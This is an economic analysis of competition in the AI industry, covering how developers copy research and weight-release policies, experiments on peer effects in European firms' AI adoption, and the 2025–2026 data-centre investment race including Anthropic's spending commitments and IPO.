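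The share of spending that goes to final runs is also an imperfect guide to how much a follower saves by copying. MiniMax spent about $109 million outside its final runs, compared with OpenAI's $4.5 billion. Much of that difference is because MiniMax's models are smaller and weaker, but some of it may come from copying. A follower could save a great deal without changing the share if it cut spending on experiments and final runs by the same proportion.

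The leading company has to recover its research costs before rivals catch up. If a new method costs $1 billion to develop and earns an extra $20 million a week until a rival matches it, a one-year lead just covers the cost. A seven-week lead earns only $140 million, and the method would have to earn about $143 million a week to break even in that time.

A fast-growing market can provide that kind of increase. Cloutier and colleagues put the rise in Anthropic's annual recurring revenue since May 2025 at more than $65 billion. Customers also don't leave a company as soon as a rival matches its benchmark scores. Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on Cloutier and colleagues' own tests, but they still preferred Fable for daily work. Closed models took 96% of revenue between May and September 2025 on OpenRouter, a marketplace that offers developers hundreds of models, according to Tom's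 Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

The leading AI companies have kept doing research even though others copy them, while a simple theory of spillovers might predict that they would give it up. Epoch AI argues that small leads pressure companies to keep building better models or to offer better services around them. One would expect this in a contest.

Short leads also make it harder for a leader to delay a release for safety testing. Seven extra weeks of testing would have taken up about 13% of GPT-4's time as the leading model. For the median leader since then, seven weeks is the whole lead, unless rivals wait too. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. They estimate a gap of 114 days for Claude Fable 5, assuming its training ended in mid-February 2026. Companies do other things in that time besides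 safety testing, and 114 days is still more than twice the median lead. Leaders have evidently not shortened their preparation to the length of a typical lead, perhaps because their rivals need time to prepare as well.

Secrecy is another way to protect a lead, and it can conflict with safety. When OpenAI published its pretraining results in November 2026, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that they would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. In the passage Mowshowitz quotes, Pachocki judged shared safety measures urgent enough to outweigh that disadvantage.

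### Copying the decision to release weights

Companies have imitated one another's release policies too. Epoch AI reports that Baidu, a Chinese technology company previously committed to closed models, released ERNIE 4.5 with open weights and cited DeepSeek as a reason. Other companies released open-weight models in the months after DeepSeek's R1, including MiniMax in June 2025, Moonshot and Z.ai in July, and OpenAI in August (Lambert 2026, in *Open Language Models*).

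The order of these releases is weak evidence of copying, and Alibaba had been publishing Qwen's weights since before R1. Baidu's explanation is better evidence, because a company rarely names the rival it is following. But even Baidu could see the results of DeepSeek's decision as well as the decision itself. R1's release had shown that open weights could win users quickly. DeepSeek's app briefly overtook ChatGPT in Apple's App Store, and Nvidia's shares fell almost 20% within days. A good free model also makes it harder to charge for a closed one. Baidu could have been learning from DeepSeek's success, protecting its own business or both.

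Some companies later moved away from open models. Mark Zuckerberg published an essay in July 2024 arguing that open models were the way forward, but in April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark without its weights. Epoch AI says that Meta still planned to offer open versions eventually, and that Alibaba was leaning further towards closed releases. This shift could have happened because the companies had copied one another on weak evidence, or because their models had become too expensive to give away.

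A company that regrets copying a training method can drop it from its next model. Releasing a model's weights is harder to undo, because people who have downloaded them can keep using and sharing the model after the company changes its policy.

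## Experiments on whether firms adopt AI because rivals do, 2025 and 2026

In three European experiments, economists told randomly chosen firms how many similar firms had adopted AI, then checked whether this changed the firms' plans or behaviour. These were ordinary firms that use AI rather than develop it. The experiments are a better way to study why firms follow one another than AI developers' release dates, which show only how quickly developers do so.

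### What random selection adds

A firm's plans to adopt AI may match what it expects its rivals to do only because they serve similar customers, or because its manager is enthusiastic about AI and assumes everyone else is too.

Firms may adopt AI at the same time because they have similar customers, share the same enthusiasm or see the same public news. Experiments account for these common causes by choosing at random which firms learn about rivals' adoption. In the simplest design, economists ask every firm to guess what share of similar firms has adopted a technology. They tell a random half of the firms the measured share, then ask all of them what they expect rivals to do and what they plan to do themselves. The common causes affect both halves equally on average, so if the halves' plans differ by more than chance would explain, the information caused the difference.

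The design can also measure how strongly firms respond. *The Innovation Race* (Cullen, Faia and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two firms that both underestimate adoption by rivals by ten points. One is told the measured figure and raises its estimate by eight points, leaving it two points too low. If this raises its own chance of adopting by six points, the slope of its response is 6/8, or 0.75 points for each extra point of expected adoption by rivals.

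Economists average over firms that made different errors, including some that guessed too high and should scale back their plans. They have to assume that firms with worse guesses react more strongly only because the news surprised them more.

### Italy: a response for robots, but not clearly for AI

Cullen and colleagues ran their experiment in the Bank of Italy's 2025 survey of firms with at least 20 employees. About 3,080 firms answered the main questions. They guessed what share of firms of similar size in their sector used AI, robots or both, and on average their guesses were 24.6 percentage points too low.

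The information raised the share of rivals that firms expected to be using these technologies by 2027 from 19.3% to 27.4%, and the share of firms planning to use robots from 37.6% to 44.3%. For robots, each one-percentage-point rise in expected adoption by rivals raised a firm's own chance of planning to use them by an estimated 0.704 percentage points.

For AI, the slopes were close to zero, at 0.020 for predictive AI and 0.066 for generative AI. But the standard errors were about 0.24, so the data are compatible with a slope as high as 0.5. Cullen and colleagues suggest that firms may respond less to rivals' use of AI because much of it is still experimental, whereas robots are an established technology that many firms use extensively. The experiment's design may also have contributed, because firms heard a single figure for AI and robots combined, which a manufacturer could easily have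 taken as news about robots.

Another flaw in the survey was that about 95% of firms could go back and change their guess after reading the measured figure, and some apparently did. Cullen and colleagues therefore used data from the uninformed firms to predict what each firm would have guessed, based on its other characteristics. Using predicted guesses makes the slopes less certain, but the simple comparison of informed and uninformed firms does not depend on the guesses.

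### The euro area: a response to rivals at home

Three of the same economists helped to run a larger experiment in a European Central Bank survey in late 2025. *Innovation without borders?*, by Baumann, Cullen and colleagues, analyses 3,316 firms in twelve countries. This time the information was only about AI. Informed firms learned what share of similar firms in their own country had invested in AI, and what share had in Germany, France and Italy.

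Uninformed firms planned to put 8.33% of their investment over the next twelve months into AI, while informed firms planned 10.13%. The 1.8 percentage point difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Some firms had badly misjudged AI investment in their own country but were nearly right about the three large countries, or the reverse, so Baumann and colleagues could estimate the effects of domestic and foreign peers separately. When a firm expected the share of its domestic peers investing in AI to be one percentage point higher, it raised the share of its own investment going to AI by 0.570 percentage points. The estimate for foreign peers was −0.224 and not statistically significant.

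This is the best evidence so far that news about rivals changes firms' plans for AI. It doesn't necessarily conflict with the Italian result, which was imprecise and measured whether firms planned to use AI at all rather than how much they planned to spend on it.

The figures that firms heard were rough. Baumann and colleagues calculated them from an earlier survey for each combination of country, sector and size, and some groups were tiny. Larger Finnish construction firms heard that 75% of their peers had invested in AI, a figure based on eight firms. The comparison between firms that heard a figure and firms that didn't is still valid, because chance decided which firms heard one. But the rough figures make it harder to say how wrong the firms' own guesses were.

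### Germany: what firms did a year later

The German experiment began earlier and followed firms for longer. In *Firms' AI Adoption*, Menkhoff (2024) registered a plan to divide about 6,000 firms into three groups in June 2024. One group would receive no information, another would hear about studies in which generative AI had greatly improved productivity, and the third would hear how many firms in their own industry used AI. This design gives some firms direct evidence about the technology and others evidence only about their peers.

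*Belief Updating and AI Adoption* (Menkhoff, 2025) found that firms became more optimistic about AI's effect on productivity after receiving the information. Among firms where the survey respondent had a lot of authority over decisions, those that had become more optimistic were more likely to have adopted AI a year later. So information can change what firms do as well as what they say they will do, at least when it reaches someone with enough authority. However, both kinds of information could change beliefs about productivity, so this result does not isolate the influence of rivals.

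News about competitors also led firms that already used AI to cut their prices and made those that had not yet adopted it more optimistic about their business.

### Learning from rivals or fearing them

Firms may follow their rivals because they learn from them or because they fear falling behind. The stronger response to domestic peers fits both explanations, because firms in the same country compete more closely and work under more similar conditions.

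Baumann and colleagues tried to separate learning from other firms from fear of rivals by comparing markets. A monopolist could learn from firms elsewhere but would have no rival to fear, so fear should matter more where competition is stronger. The slope was indeed higher in less concentrated markets (0.803) than in more concentrated ones (0.418). It was also higher for firms with smaller sales and firms that exported less.

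These comparisons are weak. In the less concentrated markets, the information did not shift beliefs about domestic and foreign rivals distinctly enough to give a reliable slope. The gap between the two slopes is about 0.39, smaller than its standard error of roughly 0.43. In Italy the pattern for robots was reversed, and the slope was 0.734 in more concentrated markets and 0.567 in less concentrated ones, though that difference could also be due to chance. Cullen and colleagues conclude that fear of rivals is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

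Market concentration may also be a poor measure of how much firms fear their rivals. A firm with two large rivals may worry about each of them far more than a restaurant with a hundred competitors worries about any one of them.

German firms that cut their prices on hearing that competitors use AI were probably responding to competition. But the same news made firms without AI more optimistic about their business, which would be surprising if they mainly feared being left behind. They may have learned that AI could help them too. Both competition and learning therefore seem to influence firms, but nobody has measured how much each contributes.

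Even learning from rivals isn't necessarily herding, and the Italian and euro-area experiments did not test whether firms gave too little weight to their own evidence.

### How far one push could spread

If firms respond to one another, a change that starts with a few of them can spread. Suppose a subsidy raises AI adoption by one point. With a slope of 0.57, other firms respond by adding 0.57 points, which leads to another 0.57 × 0.57 = 0.32 points, and so on. The total is

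1 + 0.57 + 0.57² + … = 1/(1 − 0.57) ≈ 2.3 points.

The same arithmetic works in reverse, so a one-point fall would grow to 2.3 points.

This calculation assumes that firms notice what their rivals do, but the survey suggests that they often don't. Baumann and colleagues found almost no relationship between a country's actual rate of AI investment and what firms there believed it to be. Even when an interviewer read out the measured figure, firms gave it a weight of only about 0.35 and relied on their earlier guess for the rest.

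It also assumes that firms carry out their plans, but they may forget, run short of money or change their minds. The registered plan for the Italian experiment, *An Experiment on AI Adoption*, includes asking some of the firms again a year later. For the euro area, *Innovation Across Borders* proposed comparing firms by their access to credit, because a firm that learns it is behind may not be able to afford to catch up. Baumann and colleagues do not report that comparison.

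If beliefs reflect a fraction t of any real change, and firms carry out a fraction h of their plans, the total effect of a one-point push becomes 1/(1 − 0.57 × t × h). The table shows how quickly the effect shrinks as t and h fall. The 35% comes from the weight that firms gave to the figure they heard, and the 50% is only an illustration.

| Share of a real change that reaches firms' beliefs | Share of plans carried out | Total effect of a one-point push |
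|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 2.3 points |
| 100% | 50% | 1.4 points |
| 35% | 100% | 1.2 points |
| 35% | 50% | 1.1 points |

Also, the slope of 0.57 links the share of peers that invest in AI to a different quantity, the share of a firm's own investment that goes to AI, so the output of one round cannot simply become the input of the next. About 78% of uninformed firms already planned to spend something on AI. If those firms spend more, the share of firms investing does not change, and the chain could stop after one round.

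Baumann and colleagues also estimated a slope with the same kind of quantity on both sides, by asking only whether a firm planned to invest in AI at all. The slope was 0.544, close to the main estimate, but its standard error was 0.392, so the true value could easily be zero.

The main slope is uncertain too. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.24 to 0.90, which implies a total effect between 1.3 and 10 points. The slope estimate also depends on the negative estimate for foreign peers. If foreign peers have no effect, the slope is the ratio of the average changes. The information raised expected investment by domestic peers by 4.3 points and firms' own planned share by 1.8, which gives a slope of 0.42 and a total effect of 1.7 points. The figure of 2.3 is best treated as an illustration of how influence could spread.

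### Why underestimating rivals means less adoption

If firms invest more when they expect more from their rivals, those that underestimate their rivals will invest less than they would with accurate information. In the euro-area survey, on average, firms' guesses were 14 points too low for domestic peers and 7 points too low for foreign ones. Baumann and colleagues conclude that such errors may cause underinvestment in AI, and suggest governments could run cheap campaigns to tell firms what their peers are doing.

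This is the opposite of the shared optimism that led railway investors and telecommunications companies to build too much. It suggests that overestimating how many others had adopted AI did not lead ordinary firms to adopt it.

A firm may invest less in AI than it would if it were better informed, yet still invest enough for the good of the economy. If news that rivals have adopted AI increases investment mainly by making firms afraid of one another, a campaign to spread that news could push them all into spending that leaves none of them ahead. If firms learn from the news, its value depends on how much their peers knew when they adopted AI, so a count of firms that are still experimenting is weak evidence that the technology is profitable.

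Cyprus Mail's *Firms boost AI use but skills shortages hold back progress* (2026) describes a European Central Bank study that found no significant overall difference in productivity between firms that used AI and those that did not. In technology sectors, however, firms that used AI were more likely to report higher productivity.

The size of the underestimate is also uncertain, especially in Italy. The Bank of Italy's survey found that about 28% of firms used AI in 2025, while a European Union survey found 8.2%. The EU survey included smaller firms and asked different questions, which may explain much of the gap. But a manager who guessed low may have used a stricter definition of AI use.

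### From firms that use AI to firms that develop it

The experiments show that beliefs about rivals can change real managers' plans, even when nothing else about their situation has changed. Such beliefs probably influence the leaders of frontier developers too, but the size of the effect, and perhaps its direction, could be very different for them.

Ordinary firms have many rivals and know little about what most of them are doing, whereas frontier developers have only a few and can test each other's products on the day they come out. OpenAI already knows that Google trains large models, so being told this would not change its behavior. The important unknowns are a rival's unreleased models, its future budget and how much effort it puts into safety, and developers could overestimate or underestimate any of these. If they overestimate how far ahead their rivals are, the same kind of response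 would lead them to spend too much.

The weak response to foreign peers probably does not carry over to AI developers either. A builder in Portugal rarely competes with one in Germany, but AI developers sell similar products around the world. DeepSeek's success, for example, put pressure on American companies as well as Chinese ones.

In a small group, each company can also expect its decisions to affect the others. Suppose four developers each respond to the average spending of the other three, again with a slope of 0.57. If one of them raises its spending by $1 billion for its own reasons, each rival eventually adds about $370 million, and their response leads the first developer to add another $210 million. In a market with thousands of firms, a single firm's decision would barely affect any of its rivals.

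By the same arithmetic, if a developer cut its spending by $1 billion, each rival would cut its own by $370 million. But rivals might instead see a chance to take the lead and spend more. Nobody has measured the slope for frontier developers, so both its sign and its size are uncertain.

Repeating these experiments with developers would be difficult. With six companies, there are only 20 ways to choose three to inform, so even the clearest possible result would have a one in 20 chance of arising by luck. Researchers could instead randomly vary what individual managers hear, for example about how much rivals spend on safety work. They would have to stop colleagues from telling each other what they heard and find out whether a manager's changed opinion affected the company's budget.

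Ordinary firms are also developers' customers. If some buy AI because their rivals do, a developer may mistake their purchases for independent evidence that AI is useful. That demand could also fall quickly. In the euro-area survey, 70% of firms used AI but only 9% used it significantly, so many could stop without much disruption if they saw their rivals losing interest.

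## The data-centre investment race of 2025 and 2026

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent about $360 billion on capital expenditure in 2025 and planned to spend about twice as much in 2026. Much of this money pays for data centres that will serve AI developers and the firms that buy from them. If those customers lose interest, the four companies will have built too many data centres.

### How the plans grew

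*What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) took the companies' past capex from their annual reports and most of their 2026 forecasts from earnings releases. *Die 730-Milliarden-Dollar-Schlacht* (2026), an article on a German investors' website, collected the newer forecasts that companies gave in October and November. No company had published a formal figure for 2027 by June 2026, so the last column gives Wachter and Wachter's estimates. All figures are in billions of dollars.

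| Company | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, earlier forecast | 2026, autumn forecast | 2027, estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 83 | 132 | 200 | 220 | 285 |
| Alphabet | 53 | 91 | 180 | 200 | 255 |
| Microsoft | 44 | 65 | 175 | 170 | 250 |
| Meta | 39 | 72 | 135 | 140 | 195 |
| Total | 219 | 360 | 690 | 730 | 985 |

Microsoft's figures for 2024 and 2025 cover years ending in June, while its autumn forecast covers the calendar year. The totals also include some spending unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's spending on warehouses. Wachter and Wachter calculate that the four companies and Oracle together planned to spend the equivalent of 2.4% of American GDP in 2026. Telecommunications investment peaked at about 1.5% of GDP in the late 1990s.

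Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, has said the company will spend considerably more in 2027 than in 2026. Bank of America estimates that hyperscalers' capital spending could reach $1,163 billion in 2027, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026).

DeepSeek's R1 model gave the hyperscalers an early reason to reconsider their spending, because it suggested that a good model might need much less computing power than investors had assumed. Nvidia's shares fell sharply in January 2025. Yet the four companies spent 64% more in 2025 than in 2024. The Greek newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος reported in *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη* (2025) that by the end of October, Alphabet had raised its 2025 spending forecast from $75–85 billion to $91–93 billion, and Amazon had raised its forecast from $118 billion to $125 billion.

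R1's implications for chip demand were ambiguous. If each task needs less computing power, a company can buy fewer chips, or its customers can use AI for many more tasks. The hyperscalers evidently expected more use. Such a public shock might have ended an information cascade, so the growth in spending afterwards suggests that the companies had reasons to build other than imitating one another.

It is hard to tell who follows whom, because the companies publish their plans within days of one another. In October 2025 they all raised their spending forecasts in the same week, leaving little time for any of them to change its budget in response to another's. In July 2026 Alphabet went first, raising its forecast to between $195 billion and $205 billion, and its shares fell 7.1% the next day. A week later Amazon raised its forecast by $20 billion and Meta raised the lower end of its range, while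 Microsoft kept to its plan apart from an accounting change, according to NDTV Profit's *Amazon, Microsoft Double Down On AI Spending, Easing Chip Sector Concerns*. Amazon may have been responding to Alphabet, but its own cloud revenue had also grown faster in each of the past five quarters.

Ken Gawrelski, an analyst at Wells Fargo, told NDTV Profit that 12 to 18 months earlier investors had cared about how much a company could spend and how much capacity it could add, but that they now wanted to see a return. A chief executive worried about reputation therefore had good reason to match rivals' spending in early 2025, but much less reason by July 2026, when shareholders marked down both Alphabet and Meta. Even so, both companies raised their forecasts again or kept them high in the autumn.

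### How a contest uses up the prize

Suppose five equal companies compete for a prize worth 100. If one company spends x and its rivals together spend Y, its chance of winning is x/(x + Y). Its expected profit is

100x/(x + Y) − x.

The company should keep spending until one more unit adds only one unit to its expected prize, which happens when 100Y/(x + Y)² = 1. If all five companies spend the same amount, Y = 4x, so x = 16. Together they spend 80 to win 100. Each expects to win 20, which leaves 4 after subtracting the 16 it spent.

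If one company alone cut its spending to 8, it would expect to keep only about 3. If all five cut their spending to 8, each would still have a one-in-five chance of winning and would expect to keep 12. But any one company could then raise its spending to about 25 and expect to keep 19. An agreement to spend less therefore needs a way to stop companies from breaking it.

Goswami describes heavy investment as the dominant choice for any large company, meaning the best choice whatever rivals do. In this example, however, the best amount depends on what rivals spend. If one company raised its spending from 16 to 26, the best response for any of the others would be to cut its own to about 12, because each unit would now buy a smaller chance of winning.

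So a contest for a fixed prize does not explain why all the hyperscalers raised their plans together. They would do so if they all came to think the prize was larger. If the prize they expected doubled to 200, each company would spend 32. They might have good evidence of a larger prize, or they might be reading too much into one another's budgets. Either way, competition would lead them to spend most of the extra value they expect.

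### The estimate of 1.5 times the efficient level

Real data centres also create new value, so the example exaggerates the waste. *The AI investment race*, the working paper from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), models companies that compete for a few dominant positions in a market whose size depends on how productive AI turns out to be. The model's numbers are based on company accounts and disclosed deals. Under conservative assumptions, the companies invest about 1.5 times the efficient amount. The ratio rises to about three where demand is less elastic, so that lower prices attract fewer extra sales.

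Suppose a data centre costs $10 billion and earns its owner $12 billion. If demand is elastic enough that $11 billion of this comes from new uses of AI, the industry as a whole gains $1 billion. If demand is less elastic, perhaps only $5 billion comes from new uses and the other $7 billion comes from rivals' customers. The owner still makes a $2 billion profit, but the industry as a whole loses $5 billion.

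If the two ratios applied to the $730 billion planned for 2026, the excess would be about $240 billion or $490 billion.

Racing also makes companies build too early. Suppose a data centre costs 10 and will earn 25 if demand is strong or 2 if it is weak, with equal chances. Building now brings an expected profit of 3.5. A company without rivals would do better to wait and build only if demand proved strong, for an expected profit of 7.5. But if a rival would take half the market in the meantime, the expected profit from waiting would fall to 1.25. All the companies therefore build now, and they all lose money if demand is weak.

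Debt makes such losses more dangerous. A company with $100 billion of chips and $60 billion of debt could still repay its lenders if the chips lost 30% of their value, but not if they lost 50%. A fire sale could cause the larger loss and endanger companies that had been safe. The working paper also traces how one company's failure could spread to others that have invested in it or depend on its payments. This spread is more dangerous when a few companies account for most of these links.

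The BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026* uses the same model to compare a scenario where AI delivers the expected revenue with one where productivity is half as high and some funding is withdrawn. The more the companies have committed, the less the sector has left after paying for its investment and debts. In the second scenario, the sector could lose money overall.

These results depend on the assumption that only a few companies can win. Amazon, Microsoft and Google have been expanding their cloud businesses quickly, and the best AI models are close in ability. If many companies can share the market, they have less reason to race for a dominant position. Sharing the market would not guarantee good returns, since close competition pushes prices down.

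### How large a boom would justify the spending

Wachter and Wachter assume the opposite, that companies invest only if they expect at least to break even. They then calculate how much more productive AI must have become to make the planned investment worthwhile.

The four hyperscalers and Oracle spent $155 billion in 2022. If a quarter of their equipment wears out each year and they were only replacing it, they owned equipment worth 155/0.25 = $620 billion. In the model, when AI becomes m times as productive, it becomes profitable to own m times as much equipment. The companies must pay for that expansion and for replacements over the four years from 2024 to 2027, so their total investment is

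620 × (m − 1 + 0.25 + 0.75m).

The first two terms in the brackets cover the expansion, and the other two cover the replacements. Setting the total equal to $2,452 billion, the amount spent or expected over those years, gives m ≈ 2.7.

The estimate for 2027 makes up more than two-fifths of the $2,452 billion. Applying the same method only to the years 2024 to 2026 gives an increase of about 2.0 times, so the result depends heavily on spending that had not yet happened.

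If each company had built only for its own AI business and expected to be the only one to survive, the required increase would range from 2.0 times for Amazon to 6.1 times for Oracle.

Wachter and Wachter estimate what managers would need to believe, not whether those beliefs are correct. They acknowledge that managers may be too optimistic, as they were about fibre in the 1990s, or may be racing for market shares that they cannot all win. They note that cautious managers sometimes invest too little, in which case the true boom would be larger than 2.7.

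The BIS and Wachter and Wachter could both be partly right. If the companies are investing 1.5 times the efficient amount, higher productivity has to justify only about $1,635 billion, and the same formula gives an increase of 1.9 times. If they are investing three times the efficient amount, the increase is only about 1.2 times. The same spending could therefore reflect an enormous boom with no waste or a modest one with a lot of waste. Sales give a better idea of which is closer to the truth.

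### Revenue and cash

Cloud revenue growth accelerated during 2026. Techzine's *Quarterly results* (2026) reports year-on-year increases in the first quarter of 63% at Google, 40% at Microsoft's Azure and 28% at Amazon's AWS. *Die 730-Milliarden-Dollar-Schlacht* reports increases of 103%, 48% and 39% in the third quarter. By then, AWS had also more than doubled its backlog of signed orders, to $578 billion.

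Computing power was also scarce. Anthropic's customers needed more than the company had contracted for, so it bought $5 billion of short-term capacity at much higher prices than under its long-term contracts. Telecommunications companies in 2001, by contrast, had far more fibre than they could use.

This is good evidence that the hyperscalers did not build too much in 2024 and 2025, but weaker evidence about data centres that will open in 2028. The BIS warns that shortages can make overinvestment worse, because companies sign long contracts to secure future supply and must keep paying if demand is lower than expected.

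The hyperscalers' spending is also reducing their free cash flow, the money left after a company pays for its operations and investments. The four spent $207 billion on capex in the third quarter of 2026, up from $113 billion a year earlier, according to Finance.ua's *Техногіганти втратили $900 млрд капіталізації через ШІ*, a summary of a Financial Times report. The combined free cash flow of Alphabet, Amazon and Meta fell from $36.4 billion to minus $45.2 billion, while Microsoft's was still positive at $18.6 billion.

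Negative free cash flow makes the companies depend more on lenders, though it is normal for a company that is expanding fast and does not mean the investment is bad. The four hyperscalers and Oracle sold $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, LaC News24 reports. The rating agency Moody's warned in July that such spending could threaten credit quality, according to The Daily Upside's *Meta, Microsoft and Amazon Test Limits of Investor Appetite for AI Spending* (2026). Moody's considered the largest companies' finances very strong, but rated Oracle only two steps above junk.

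### When suppliers fund their customers

Some of the revenue that seems to justify the spending comes from customers the sellers have funded. In September 2025, for example, Nvidia pledged to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, which would use the money to buy Nvidia's chips.

Suppose Nvidia invests $10 billion in OpenAI, which spends it all on chips that cost Nvidia $3 billion to make. Nvidia records $10 billion of sales and $7 billion of profit on them, but the money it received was its own. In effect, it has exchanged chips that cost $3 billion to make for shares in OpenAI. Those shares could be a very good investment if OpenAI later earns enough from its customers. Otherwise, they may become worthless, and the recorded sales will have made demand for chips look stronger than it was.

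Suppliers in many industries have financed their customers, and they may know better than a bank whether a customer will succeed. But they risk judging demand by orders they funded themselves.

Some deals link the same companies in several ways. Anthropic agreed to rent computing power from Lambda, a cloud company, for about $35 billion. Nvidia is an investor in Lambda, sold it the chips and holds the lease on the data centre, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic’s $35 billion Lambda Deal*.

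Amazon's backlog is another example. Anthropic has promised to pay Amazon, one of its shareholders, at least $110 billion, equal to about a fifth of the AWS backlog. Wachter and Wachter also based their 2027 estimate for Amazon partly on commitments by Anthropic and OpenAI. The hyperscalers' plans therefore depend partly on these two developers earning enough to pay.

Suppliers may also promise to cover a customer's debts. In October 2026, three banks and the investment firm Blackstone agreed to finance a new company that will buy $63 billion of equipment from the chipmaker Broadcom and lease it to Anthropic. If Anthropic stops paying and the equipment sells for less than 72.5% of the amount still owed, Broadcom will make up the difference, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* (2026). If $10 billion were still owed and the equipment sold for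 $4 billion, Broadcom would pay $3.25 billion and the lenders would lose $2.75 billion.

Broadcom's guarantee protects the lenders, but the company would have to pay when AI chip prices were low and its own sales were probably falling. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a finance professor at Columbia Business School, says such guarantees may reduce the risk to each lender while concentrating it in the wider financial system.

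### What Anthropic has promised to spend

Anthropic had to disclose its finances before it could sell shares to the public. Estimates of its computing commitments differed widely. In September, Reuters saw a confidential draft filing in which Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion with six partners, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*. Anthropic blacked out the total in its first public filing, on 26 October. MarketWatch later added up the individual deals to get as much as $807 billion. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) points out that this figure mixed firm commitments with possible spending.

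Anthropic reported $895.4 billion in data-centre spending commitments in an amended filing on 2 November. The breakdown below comes from Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026).

| Part of Anthropic's commitments | Amount |
|---|---|
| Total contracts and leases, to 2045 | $895.4 billion |
| Due within 12 months of 30 September 2026 | $69.8 billion |
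| Due by the end of 2030 | $447.5 billion |
| Subject to cancellation rights or conditions such as financing | $213.8 billion |
| Minimum payments to Google, to July 2033 | $121.3 billion |
| Minimum payments to Amazon, to April 2036 | $110 billion |
| Minimum payments to Microsoft, from November 2026 | $44.9 billion |

The rows overlap, so they do not add up to the total. Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft even if it does not use the computing power. It can cancel its deal with SpaceX, worth up to $120.5 billion, on 90 days' notice from March 2027.

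Anthropic's commitments due by the end of 2030 average about $105 billion a year. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $17 billion, or $68 billion a year. If revenue grew by 10% each quarter, it would pass $105 billion a year after five quarters, though Anthropic also has to pay staff and other costs. Revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter, down from 144% in the second. Anthropic could plausibly meet the commitments if growth stays fairly strong, but they would be very dangerous if growth stopped.

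Little of what Anthropic has committed to spend appears in its own capex, which was only $482 million in the first half of 2026. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that by the end of June the company had also signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started. Other companies build and own the data centres, and they can borrow to do so because Anthropic has promised to pay them. Adding Anthropic's commitments to the hyperscalers' capex would therefore count some buildings and chips twice.

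Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of the year, but $72.4 billion of this came from a rise in the value of notes that investors can exchange for shares. This rise cost the company no cash, as Hindustan Times explains in *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026). Anthropic's ordinary business made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third.

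Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that at most 27% of Anthropic's spending on computing in the first half went to serving customers, while at least 66% went to training, research and internal use. After paying to serve its customers, Anthropic kept 85 cents of every dollar of revenue.

Anthropic could therefore make a large profit for a while if it stopped developing new models. It would probably lose customers once rivals offered better models, so it has to keep spending to protect its existing revenue. A company in a contest with its rivals would have accounts like these, although the same research also created products that customers wanted.

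The commitments also affect how easily Anthropic could slow down for safety reasons. It owes about $1.3 billion a week over the coming year, and much of that is due whether or not it trains new models. A short pause in training may cost less than the full amount, because Anthropic could use the computers to serve customers as long as demand exceeds supply. If demand weakened, a pause would leave it paying for idle computers.

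### The autumn sell-off and Anthropic's listing

After Alphabet reported its third-quarter results in October 2026, its shares fell 12.3% in one day. The fall erased about $500 billion of its market value, the company's largest one-day loss, even though its cloud revenue had doubled. Together the four hyperscalers lost almost $900 billion in market value after their reports. On 5 November the Nasdaq 100, a technology-heavy index of large companies, fell 6.4%.

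Investors worried about debt, possible restrictions on AI after the Democrats' gains in the American midterm elections and, later, the sudden departure of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history* (2026), a CBS News report.

The fall looks more like a reassessment of which companies could afford the race than a general retreat from AI. Investors had learned that Meta's free cash flow had turned negative for the first time since it went public in 2012, and Google's managers had admitted that AI answers did not yet earn as much from advertising as ordinary search results. Microsoft, the only one of the four with positive free cash flow, avoided a large fall. But some of the worries were old. Moody's had warned about debt in July, and a sharp fall on old news is what one would expect if investors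 had been relying on one another's confidence.

Share prices can also fall without any new information. During an earlier drop in July, the hedge fund Situational Awareness sold some of the shares it held after losses, and NDTV Profit suggests these sales may have pushed some AI shares down further.

The sell-off affected what investors would pay for Anthropic. In early October, prospective buyers thought it might be worth up to $2 trillion, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). They lowered this to between $1.4 trillion and $1.5 trillion after the company briefed them on its finances, and to between $1.2 trillion and $1.3 trillion after the whole market fell on 5 November. The market's fall may have changed the return they demanded or simply made them more nervous.

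Demand recovered quickly. On 19 November Anthropic became the first frontier developer whose main business is AI models to list its shares. It sold them at $83 each, above its planned range of $70 to $78, and raised a record $81.3 billion. The shares closed up 17% on the first day, at $97.17. That valued the company at about $1.8 trillion, counting all the shares it may have to issue, such as those promised to staff. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) noted that the wider Nasdaq market was still more than 11% below its early October level.

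Some buyers of Anthropic's shares had not formed a view of the company's prospects. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) reports an estimate that index funds would buy up to 30% of the shares on offer by the end of the year. These funds buy whatever is in the index, so other investors can learn nothing about Anthropic's value from their purchases. Lukas Muehlbauer of the research firm IPOX suggested that some other buyers simply did not want to miss a rare opportunity.

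Anthropic also raised $26 billion privately from seven companies, including Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Broadcom. All four supply its computing power or the chips for it, so almost a quarter of the $107 billion it raised came from another round in which suppliers funded their customer.

### Herding, a contest or good investment?

The evidence suggests that the hyperscalers were mainly competing for a real and growing market. Their executives feared building too little more than building too much, and they kept spending after shareholders began to punish them for it. Rapid growth in cloud revenue gave them good reason to think the market had become larger, which helps explain why they all raised their spending plans together.

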